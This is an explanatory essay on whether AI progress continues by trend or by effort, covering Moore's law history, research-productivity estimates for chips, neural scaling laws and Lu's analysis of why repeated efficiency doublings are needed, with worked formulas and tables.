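# Does AI progress continue by itself? Scaling laws, hardware trends and the research behind efficiency gains

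## What does it mean to assume that AI progress will continue?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often rest on trends. The price of computation fell throughout the twentieth century, and over the past decade developers have learned to train AI systems with less and less of it. A forecaster can extend both trends by ten years and ask what a system built with that much computation could do. Whether this is sound depends on what drives the trends. On the trend view, they are regular enough to extend without considering anything but the passage of time. On the effort view, growing research effort and spending cause the trends, which last only while both keep growing, so a forecast has to account for them.

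### Basic terms

The best known of these trends is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip at regular intervals. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the doubling he had seen that year would continue at least in the short term. He lengthened the interval from one year to two in 1975, and it later settled at about 18 months, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*. If the number of components doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in a decade.

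People also use the name "Moore's law" loosely for any steady fall in the cost of computing. According to the magazine Asterisk, manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip after 2011, but the cost of each transistor stopped falling. For someone training an AI system, the important measure is price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It can rise even when transistors get no cheaper, for example because designers tailor the chip to the arithmetic that AI needs. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023.

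Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends on the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model learns from. It is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from at least 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations.

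A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error, called its "loss", falls as its training compute, size and data grow. The better a model predicts the next piece of text, the lower its loss. In the law that OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −k, where k, the scaling exponent, is about 0.05. As Asterisk explains it, ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase lowers the remaining loss by another 11 percent, so halving the loss takes six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute.

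Developers can also get more out of the same computation. Software efficiency rises when it takes less training compute to reach a fixed capability, and many papers call this growth algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives the example of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B, with about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models.

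Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a reference year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that a model with a new technique performs like a model of the old design trained with more compute, and that the ratio between the two amounts of compute is the efficiency gain. If today's methods are five times as efficient as those of 2023, a training run of 10²⁶ operations counts as 5 × 10²⁶ in 2023 terms.

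### The accounting identity

The money spent on a training run, multiplied by price-performance, gives training compute. Multiplying again by software efficiency gives effective compute. The same relation holds for growth from one year to the next:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in software efficiency

"Spending" here means the cost of the training run alone, which rises if the developer uses more chips or runs them for longer. It excludes what chipmakers and AI developers spend on research. The formula is true by definition, so it only shows how much each factor has to contribute.

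If spending on the largest training run quadruples every year, price-performance rises by a quarter, and software efficiency doubles, then effective compute grows by 4 × 1.25 × 2, or tenfold, each year. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but the total is plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also arrives at about tenfold a year, by what it calls a conservative estimate. The software factor is the hardest to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two to six times a year, and using six instead of two would raise the yearly product from 10 to 30.

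If chips and software stopped improving, price-performance and software efficiency would each contribute a factor of 1, and spending would have to grow tenfold a year to keep up the tenfold pace. A run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 billion next year and $1 trillion in four years. The table compares this case with others, all starting from a $100 million run.

| Case | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Software efficiency, per year | Effective compute after four years | Cost of the run after four years |
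|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows | ×4 | ×1.25 | ×2 | ×10,000 | $26 billion |
| Efficiency stops, spending makes up for it | ×10 | ×1 | ×1 | ×10,000 | $1 trillion |
| Efficiency stops, spending grows as before | ×4 | ×1 | ×1 | ×256 | $26 billion |
| Spending stops growing, efficiency does not | ×1 | ×1.25 | ×2 | ×39 | $100 million |

If the 2020 scaling law holds for effective compute, the loss falls by 11 percent a year when effective compute grows tenfold each year, and by about 7 percent when it grows fourfold. Progress would therefore be slower without efficiency gains, but it would continue as long as budgets kept quadrupling.

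Growth is often easier to count in doublings. Let b be the number of times the budget doubles in a year, and g the number of times the combined efficiency of hardware and software doubles. Effective compute then doubles b + g times a year. When everything grows, b is 2 and g is about 1.3, which gives 3.3 doublings, the tenfold growth. If g is zero, b has to rise to 3.3 for the same growth. The two views disagree about where g comes from, which this arithmetic does not show.

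### The trend view

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the trend view its most ambitious form. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the computing speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The trend continued across five technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, the last of which Moore's law describes. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing costs to keep falling, because he believed that a new technology takes over whenever an old one exhausts its potential.

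The record is impressive, though a sample of famous machines may favour those that were unusually good for their price. The record also covers only cases in which a successor arrived. To explain why a successor should be ready each time, Kurzweil relies on a general theory of biological and technological evolution rather than anything specific to computing.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributes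 this pattern to the continued exponential fall in the cost of computation. Researchers plan as if their computers were fixed, he wrote, but in little more than the length of a typical project "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

Sutton does not ask why more computation becomes available. For his purpose he hardly needs to, because an AI researcher choosing a method has no influence on the chip industry and can treat its progress as a given. A forecaster looking twenty years ahead also has to predict whether that progress will continue.

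A more recent defence, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually flattens out but objects to people who announce that it is happening now. The essay cites forecasts of solar power that predicted a levelling-off year after year while deployment kept growing. It argues that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. Without that understanding, it says, the default guess should be that the trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In a simple version of this rule, a trend that is T years old has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. If the present era of AI began in 2019 and is seven years old, it has a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within the next two years.

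The rule is reasonable when forecasters have nothing else to go on, but here they know that AI budgets have been growing very fast and can ask how long that growth can last. In one of the essay's own examples, progress also depended on effort. The airspeed record stopped rising once ramjet engines reached their limit and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop something better.

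### The effort view

Economists of innovation apply this kind of explanation to trends in general. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, the improvement per unit of research effort. They found that across many industries, effort was rising substantially while productivity fell sharply. For Moore's law, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, an increase that a chart of chip density alone does not show. They interpret steady exponential growth as the result of a growing number of researchers offsetting falling productivity.

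Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares growth in software efficiency with growth in the research and development effort behind it, though data on some of the inputs are poor or missing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models software progress as depending on experiment compute, the computing power developers use to test research ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may account for most of the measured software progress.

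If these papers are right, the factors in the accounting identity are not independent. The last row of the table is then too optimistic, because a developer that stopped increasing its computing budget would probably also see its software improve more slowly.

In *The Race to Efficiency*, Chien-Ping Lu (2025) adds time to the scaling law and concludes that, without continuing efficiency gains, advanced performance could take millennia of training or an unrealistically large number of chips. Lu (2026) generalises this conclusion in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* and describes Moore's law as a shared expectation around which an industry organised its investment. Lu's argument establishes that AI needs efficiency doublings, but not that it will get them. Evidence about the resources they would require comes from the economists.

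Smil makes a different objection in *Moore's Curse*, that the success of chips has raised expectations for technology as a whole. Doubling every 18 months means growing by 46 percent a year, compounded continuously, or 59 percent from one year to the next. He compares this with American corn yields, which have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950 (a rate that takes 35 years to double them), and the fuel efficiency of new American cars, which rose by 2.5 percent a year between 1973 and 2014. Intercontinental travel sped up by 5.6 percent a year between the ocean liners of 1900 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, but has hardly become faster since.

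Smil's complaint applies to only part of the AI case. He makes an exception for fields that microchips dominate, which plainly covers hardware price-performance but less clearly covers software efficiency. Programs run on chips, but the methods for training a model do not improve merely because transistors shrink, so a forecaster who assumes they improve as fast as chips needs evidence about software.

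### A strong claim and a weak one

The trend view can mean two different things. The strong claim is that progress would continue whatever anyone spent or did. Critics tend to attribute something like this to Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), for instance, interprets his law as a claim that the Singularity, his name for a future rupture caused by extremely rapid technological change, is "not just likely but inevitable".

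Kurzweil's mechanism does not support that reading, although his tone suggests it. In 2001 he listed as a principle that when a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it, and he described the same loop in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*. His theory therefore includes effort, but he assumes that people will always supply it. Sutton writes "inevitably" without addressing effort. Hardly anyone would argue that chips would have kept improving if Intel and its competitors had closed their laboratories.

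The weak claim is that effort responds to rewards regularly enough that a forecaster can extend the trend without modelling effort separately. Better chips or better AI systems attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the next round of research. If research becomes harder, the reward for success has also grown. Epoch AI describes such a response in the case of DeepSeek, where more efficient training makes each dollar of compute more valuable, so developers are likely to spend more on compute.

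This version is compatible with much of the evidence for the effort view. Its defenders can accept that improving chip density now takes 18 times as many researchers and reply that the industry did hire them. To refute the weak claim, one would have to show that this response can fail or fall short while people are still relying on the trend, not just that effort rose along with it.

The assumption that AI progress will continue could fail for lack of money. In the illustrative example, where the largest run starts at $100 million and its cost quadruples every year, the cost passes $6 trillion in the eighth year. Growth in spending has to slow at some point, and a forecast beyond that point depends on how efficiency changes. Investors might also lose interest well before spending reaches its limit, as they did with faster aircraft.

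A good fit to past data cannot settle this. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* plotted the horizon at a 50 percent success rate against each model's release date and reported that it had doubled about every seven months over the six years to early 2025. In the discussion below the paper, one reader asked why capability should depend on the date rather than on compute, data or money. Another replied that all these inputs had been growing, so almost any chart against the date would slope upwards.

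Both views predict the same trend while inputs grow steadily, but they disagree about what happens when that growth changes. After a moderate slowdown in spending or hiring, progress should continue at about the same rate if the weak claim is true, but slow down if the effort view is true. The weak claim is the one worth testing because it has serious defenders, its prediction could turn out false, and every forecaster who extends an efficiency trend based only on time relies on it.

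## What kept Moore's law going?

Moore's law held for about half a century. Moore explained his reasoning several times during that period, and economists have since estimated how much research each doubling took.

### Moore's two forecasts

The original argument for Moore's law was about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that each component gets cheaper as more of them share a piece of silicon and its package, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore saw that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

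Moore had little data to extrapolate from. In *The End of Moore's Law*, Brooks counts four real data points on Moore's chart, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. Doubling every year for ten more years would have taken chips from 64 components to 65,536. The industry managed nine doublings in those ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*.

When Moore revised his forecast in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), he divided the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 among its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", mainly ways to reduce the space on the chip that held no components. In Intel's newest memory design, components were already packed almost as closely as possible, so he thought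 cleverness could contribute another factor of four at most. Larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied about 9.3 of the 16 doublings in those 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore concluded that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore was wrong about when the slowdown would come. He expected yearly doubling to last a few more years because of memory chips that Intel was about to produce. As he recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006), radiation from the packaging material erased data in those chips, Intel dropped them, and the slowdown began immediately. The Los Angeles Times puts the average doubling time between 1975 and 2005 at 21 months.

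The 1975 speech also contains an extrapolation that failed. Moore noted that wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, had grown about as fast as the chips and would probably keep growing. Extending that trend to 2000 gives a wafer 57 inches across. The largest in use when he wrote his retrospective measured 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches.

### A forecast that the industry worked to meet

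Intel could not stay on Moore's schedule alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) reports that Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish its technology roadmaps. The roadmaps set out what chips should look like in future years and what technology the industry would need by then.

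SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, grew out of roadmap workshops held between June 1987 and March 1988, according to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*. A national roadmap followed in 1992. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the international version continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Hundreds of scientists and engineers worked on the national roadmap, which projected that the smallest features on a chip would shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.35 in 1995, 0.25 in 1998 and 0.18 in 2001. Each step multiplies lengths by about 0.7, which roughly halves the area of a component and so doubles density every three years.

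A published schedule can help bring about what it predicts. A company that builds chip-making machines has to start work years before anyone will buy them. It loses the sale if it finishes late, and if it finishes early, the materials and chip designs its machine needs may not exist yet. A date that everyone expects removes much of this risk. Brooks describes the same effect among memory makers, who knew when customers would want the next size of chip and had samples ready. Computer designers could plan a machine around chips that didn't exist yet, so the new chips had buyers when they arrived.

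Chip companies kept up the pace because falling behind put them at a competitive disadvantage. Moore compares the industry to a property business that sells silicon for about a billion dollars an acre. A company with older technology fits less onto each acre and sells a slower product. Once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they tried to get ahead of one another, which shortened the interval to two years.

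For this reason, Mollick (2006) calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy in *Establishing Moore's Law*. Moore came close to agreeing when he said it had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

Moore's prophecy directed companies' efforts, so it partly supports each view. If companies hire and spend whatever it takes to meet a schedule, the date predicts progress well, as the trend view holds. But they could still miss the schedule if the cost rose beyond what customers would pay for.

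### Inventions behind the doubling

The first obstacle was the number of engineers. When people designed chips largely by hand, twice as many transistors took twice as many engineers. Chip design software, which manufacturers adopted from the 1980s, removed this constraint. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, roughly estimates that without such software, doubling would have ended in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per chip. Whatever the exact limit, it is hard to see how anyone could have drawn a chip with billions of transistors by hand. Moore had suggested in 1965 that "design automation procedures" might one day turn a logic diagram into a chip.

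Later obstacles were physical. A transistor is a switch, and its gate is the electrode that turns the current on and off. A layer of silicon dioxide insulated the gate from the silicon below, but by the early 2000s this layer was only a few atoms thick, and electrons leaked through it. Chip makers replaced it with a hafnium compound, which gives the gate the same control with a thicker layer. Research on such materials was under way by the mid-1990s, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips that used them.

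Shorter gates also had less control over the current, which kept flowing when the transistor was off. Engineers solved this by raising the channel that carries the current into a vertical fin and wrapping the gate around three sides of it. Researchers at Hitachi reported an early transistor of this kind in 1989. A group at the University of California, Berkeley developed the design further in the late 1990s, and Intel brought it to market in 2012.

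Extreme-ultraviolet lithography took longer still. Manufacturers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Moving from a wavelength of 193 nanometres to 13.5 required a new light source, mirrors in place of lenses, and a vacuum, because air and glass absorb light at the shorter wavelength. Japanese researchers produced the first images with this method in the mid-1980s, and manufacturers began using it for volume production of chips in 2019. Until then, they kept using the older light and exposed the same layer several times, which raised costs.

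These delays make it harder to infer the effect of research spending from chip density. A chip made in 2019 depended on work that began more than 30 years earlier. If chip makers had cut their long-term research in 1995, density might have kept rising on schedule for a decade before anyone noticed a difference.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors also made computers faster without using more electricity. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the rules for this in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. Moore had anticipated it in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster at the same power per unit area.

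The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the number of switches per second. Suppose a new generation reduces every length, and the voltage, to 0.7 of its former value. Capacitance also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to about 0.5, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often:

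0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area. A chip of the same size can hold twice as many, each 40 percent faster, without getting hotter.

This stopped in the mid-2000s because designers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, and the closer that switch-on voltage gets to zero, the more current leaks through when the transistor is off. If the lengths shrink but the voltage stays the same, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the space, so the chip produces twice the heat per unit area. Designers responded by holding processor speeds at a few billion cycles per second and putting several processors on one chip. Later they turned increasingly to specialised designs, including those for AI.

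A chart of transistor counts shows none of this, because the count kept doubling while one of the main benefits of doubling disappeared. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, calls transistor count the most optimistic measure of Moore's law because other measures of chip progress have slowed more. A forecaster who says that "the trend" continued should specify which quantity they mean.

### How many researchers did a doubling take?

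Bloom and colleagues asked whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. To measure research productivity in chips, they divided the yearly growth rate of the transistor count by the effective number of researchers. They treated that growth rate as a constant 35 percent from 1971 to 2014, which doubles the count every two years with continuous compounding (ln 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.35).

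The effective number of researchers is the total research and development spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If the companies spend $100 million when such graduates earn $50,000, they have 2,000 effective researchers, even if part of the money goes on laboratories. The method also partly accounts for talent, because a less able researcher who earns less adds less to the total.

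By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. Since the growth rate of chip density did not change, research productivity fell by the same factor. Had each researcher remained as productive as in 1971, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

The yearly rate follows from the 18-fold fall and the 43 years it took:

ln 18 ÷ 43 = 2.89 ÷ 43 = 0.067

The working paper puts the decline in research productivity at 6.8 percent a year, which corresponds to a factor of 18.6, consistent with the paper's "more than 18 times". At that rate productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort once a decade to keep transistor density doubling every two years.

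The result depends on whose research is counted. Many of these companies also work on products unrelated to denser processors, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with other definitions of relevant research.

| Research included | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 years |
| Narrow: spending weighted by each company's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 years |
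| Broad, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 years |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 years |

The Intel figure is a poor measure of the difficulty of research. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's measured research spending, so most of the increase reflects the company's growth. The 8-fold figure is more informative because it excludes much unrelated work. By 2010 only 8 percent of Intel's patents concerned semiconductors, down from 75 percent in 1970.

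### Objections to the estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They first object to Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea, which assumes that each one raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

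Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. Guzey and colleagues concede that the definition of an idea does not matter for this question. Forecasters who extend a doubling trend face the same question, because they need to know whether the next doubling will take more work than the last, however many ideas it involves.

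The second objection is that the data include too much irrelevant research. An employee of two of the companies told Guzey and colleagues that most work in the industry goes into products such as sensors, power supplies and radio chips, for which transistor density matters little. The data also assign about 102,000 effective researchers in 2014 to Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, which design chips but leave manufacturing to others.

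Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts that some of the research had other aims but doubts that this explains the whole result, because the share of chip research devoted to density would have had to fall from 100 percent to about 5 percent. Nintil tested this by counting only the chipmaker TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment. Their effective research effort still grew about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil considers this close to the narrow estimate above, but that estimate covers 43 years, so the growth Nintil found is faster, at over 10 percent a year. Part of it may reflect TSMC taking over work that other manufacturers used to do.

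Guzey and colleagues also doubt that salaries reflect talent. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 percent more than the average graduate in the data. If a few exceptional people left chips for software, companies might have hired many ordinary engineers to replace them, and the data would show a large increase in effort.

To show how much such factors could matter, they start from the 18-fold increase and adjust it. Removing research outside semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, as in the narrow estimate. They halve that to allow for new uses of semiconductors, divide by four for the loss of talent, and halve it again because older companies are more bureaucratic. This leaves research effort at half its original level.

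The last three adjustments are guesses, and they all change the result in the same direction. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and find it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues made the same point in their reply, asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of equal quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

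If the guesses about talent and bureaucracy are right, costs may have risen because researchers became less talented and companies more bureaucratic, not because ideas became harder to find. Either way, the industry had to spend more on each doubling, so we can't ignore the role of effort.

Researchers can also duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number yields less than twice the ideas, duplication accounts for part of the measured fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues consider a case in which output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power of 3/4. The 18-fold increase in effort then counts as only about 9-fold (18^0.75 ≈ 8.7). Duplication falls when companies hire fewer researchers, so a forecast based on the 18-fold figure would overstate how much a cut in effort slows progress.

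The criticisms leave the size of the increase uncertain, but no critic makes a serious case that there was no increase. An 8-fold rise is easier to defend than an 18-fold one, and the true figure could be lower.

### How the line held for so long

The trend view still has a strong record on Moore's law. In 1975 Moore saw no basic problem with shrinking circuits until lines were about a micrometre wide, and the industry went far below that. It moved from the silicon, silicon dioxide and aluminium of early chips to copper wiring, silicon stretched or compressed with germanium, and barriers of tantalum nitride. Someone who extended the two-year doubling without knowing any physics would have done well, while a forecast that progress would halt when the techniques available in 1975 ran out would have been wrong by decades.

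Money helps explain this success. By Moore's account, the industry's revenue grew a hundredfold between 1968 and the mid-2000s, so companies could afford far more research. Nintil quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's view that constant progress from exponentially growing inputs "ought to be our null hypothesis". Economies and successful companies grow exponentially, so it is no surprise if their research budgets do too. This is an example of the weak claim, because each improvement brought in the sales that paid for the next.

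The response was easier to sustain while the industry was small. When Kressel wrote *The end of Moore's Law?*, a state-of-the-art factory cost more than $10 billion, and the cost per transistor had begun to rise at the smallest sizes. Kressel reports that industry sources expected the next doubling of transistor density to take ten years instead of two. He expects computers to keep improving in other ways, such as through better connections between chips.

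A slowdown of that kind would prove wrong any forecast that extended the two-year doubling, but it would not explain why the doubling ended. Brooks attributes the end to physics, because components have become so small that they can hardly be divided again. Rising costs suggest an economic cause, but the two are hard to separate because each step closer to the size of an atom also costs more. The effect of research spending would have been easier to isolate if chip makers had frozen their budgets for it in 1985, when the physical limits were still far away, but competition gave them strong reasons not to.

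## Why does a scaling law call for repeated efficiency gains?

Chip makers kept doubling density because customers, suppliers and competitors expected it. According to Lu, AI developers also need efficiency doublings because, under a scaling law, each further cut in loss takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. Lu's first paper on this, from January 2025, turns a scaling law into a formula for how loss falls from year to year. In the second, from March 2026, Lu revises the formula and states the conclusion more strongly, writing that repeated efficiency doublings "are not optional".

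### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived OpenAI's law from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. With the best model size for each amount of training compute C, the loss L follows

L = (C_c / C)^k, with k ≈ 0.050

where C_c is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. They saw no sign of the curve flattening, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

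Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla formula, after the model that the team trained to test its results.

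Training compute is about 6ND, so for a given amount of compute, a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the data. The lowest loss comes from balancing the two penalties, which makes N grow in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If we put these back into the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and the law depends on compute alone:

L = E + K × C^(−k), with k = αβ/(α + β)

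K is another constant. The fitted values give k ≈ 0.15. This is three times the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, but here k describes only the part of the loss above E.

### Logical compute and physical burden

The scaling law contains no information about how long a training run takes or how much electricity it uses. Lu therefore separates logical compute from the physical burden of carrying it out. Logical compute is the number of operations that the model's size and data imply, counted as if the model used every parameter for every token at the same numerical precision. The physical burden is the energy that the developer has to supply, which is power multiplied by time:

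energy = logical compute ÷ efficiency

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁵ logical operations and the machines deliver 10¹² of them per joule. The run uses 10¹³ joules, or about 2.8 gigawatt-hours. If efficiency doubles, training the same model to the same loss takes half as much energy. Similarly, doubling the number of operations per dollar halves the cost.

Lu divides this kind of efficiency, which covers the whole technology, into chip efficiency, savings from less precise numbers, savings from model designs that skip part of the computation, and software that keeps the chips busy. These gains don't change the scaling law, but they reduce the resources needed to move along its curve.

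The definition is unreliable when a design changes what the model computes. In the 2025 paper, Lu compares DeepSeek's V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with Llama 3 405B. Lu counts V3's compute as if it used all 671 billion parameters for each token, and concludes that V3 was 17 times as efficient. This assumes that V3 is as good as a model that does use them all, which the comparison does not test. The arithmetic is also wrong. With the 2 trillion training tokens that Lu assigns to Llama, Llama's logical compute is 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, against 6.0 × 10²⁵ for V3. Llama's training also took about 14 times as many chip-hours, so the ratio should be about 170. Effective compute avoids the assumption about V3 because it is based on a model's results.

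### What a small exponent costs

Ignoring the floor for now, a developer has to multiply compute by y^(−1/k) to reduce the loss to a fraction y of its current value. With k = 0.048, the value in Lu's 2025 paper, each 10 percent cut in loss takes 9 times the compute and, if efficiency doesn't improve, 9 times the energy.

A single breakthrough that doubles efficiency lowers the loss by only about 3 percent for the same energy. Efficiency has to keep doubling for the loss to keep falling at a steady rate on a constant budget. This is why Lu's conclusion is about repeated gains.

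### From compute to calendar time

Lu's formula follows from the scaling law, assuming that the developer has the same energy budget every year and that efficiency doubles g times a year. Lu defines the yearly budget as average power over the year. For example, training Llama 3 405B drew about 16 megawatts at its peak, but roughly 3.5 megawatts when averaged over a whole year.

Let C₀ be the logical compute that one year's budget buys at the initial efficiency. The developer has already spent one such year on the first model. After s more years, the same budget buys compute at a rate of

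C₀ × 2^(gs) per year

Adding this up from now until year t, by integrating over s, gives the new compute:

C₀ × (2^(gt) − 1) / (g ln 2)

The natural logarithm of 2 appears because the growth is continuous. With the first year's C₀ included, the total is

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(gt) − 1) / (g ln 2))

The scaling law says that the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−k). Let X(t) be the relative excess loss, the share of the initial gap between the loss and the floor that remains in year t. It equals (C(t)/C₀)^(−k), so

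X(t) = (1 + (2^(gt) − 1) / (g ln 2))^(−k)

If efficiency doubles every two years, g is 0.5. After two years the developer has accumulated 3.9 times C₀, compared with 3 times without gains. As g approaches zero, the expression in the outer brackets approaches 1 + t, because each year adds the same amount of compute.

With steady doublings, X eventually falls by the same percentage every year. Without them, the second year of training doubles the total, but the eleventh adds only a tenth to it, so progress slows even though the developer spends as much as before.

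### The 3,000-year example

Lu applies the formula to a developer whose 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) reach a loss of 1.0 after one year, and whose target is 0.68. A model with loss L gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L), so reaching the target would raise that probability from 37 to 51 percent. Lu calls the target 50 percent accuracy, a slightly different measure that counts how often the model's first choice is right.

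The 2025 paper leaves out the floor, so the formula applies to the whole loss. The compute has to grow by a factor of

0.68^(−1/0.048) ≈ 3,100

which Lu rounds to 3,000. To do this within a year, the developer would need about 300 million GPUs. With the original 100,000, the time depends on g:

| Efficiency doublings per year (g) | Time to reach a loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 years |
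| 0.5 | 20 years |
| 1 | 11 years |
| 2 | 6 years |
| 3 | 4 years |

The rate of improvement soon matters more than the size of the initial investment. In another of Lu's scenarios, a company with 10,000 GPUs and three doublings a year reaches the target in about five years, roughly as soon as one with 150,000 GPUs and two doublings a year. Starting with 10,000 GPUs instead of the original 100,000 puts a company 3.3 doublings behind, which takes just over a year to make up at three doublings a year.

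The formula adds up the compute of successive years as if it all went into one model, but a developer who trains each model from scratch gets nothing from earlier runs. Lu defends this by arguing that organisations reuse models and build on earlier projects. Adding up the years makes little difference when efficiency is growing. If only the current year's compute counts, the 20 years become 23 and the 6 years stay at about 6. Without efficiency growth, however, the loss would then never improve, so the 3,000 years are best read as a measure of how much more compute is needed rather than as a realistic training time.

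### What if the budget grows?

Both of Lu's papers hold the budget constant, although spending on AI training has grown very fast. The following extension is the present author's own. If the budget doubles b times a year, then after s years it buys compute at a rate of C₀ × 2^(gs) × 2^(bs), which equals C₀ × 2^((g+b)s). The rest of the derivation is unchanged, with g + b in place of g:

X(t) = (1 + (2^((g+b)t) − 1) / ((g+b) ln 2))^(−k)

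Lu's 2026 paper uses k = 0.063 in its chart. With that value, the formula gives these results after ten years:

| g + b, doublings per year | Total compute, as a multiple of C₀ | Relative excess loss X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 0.52 |
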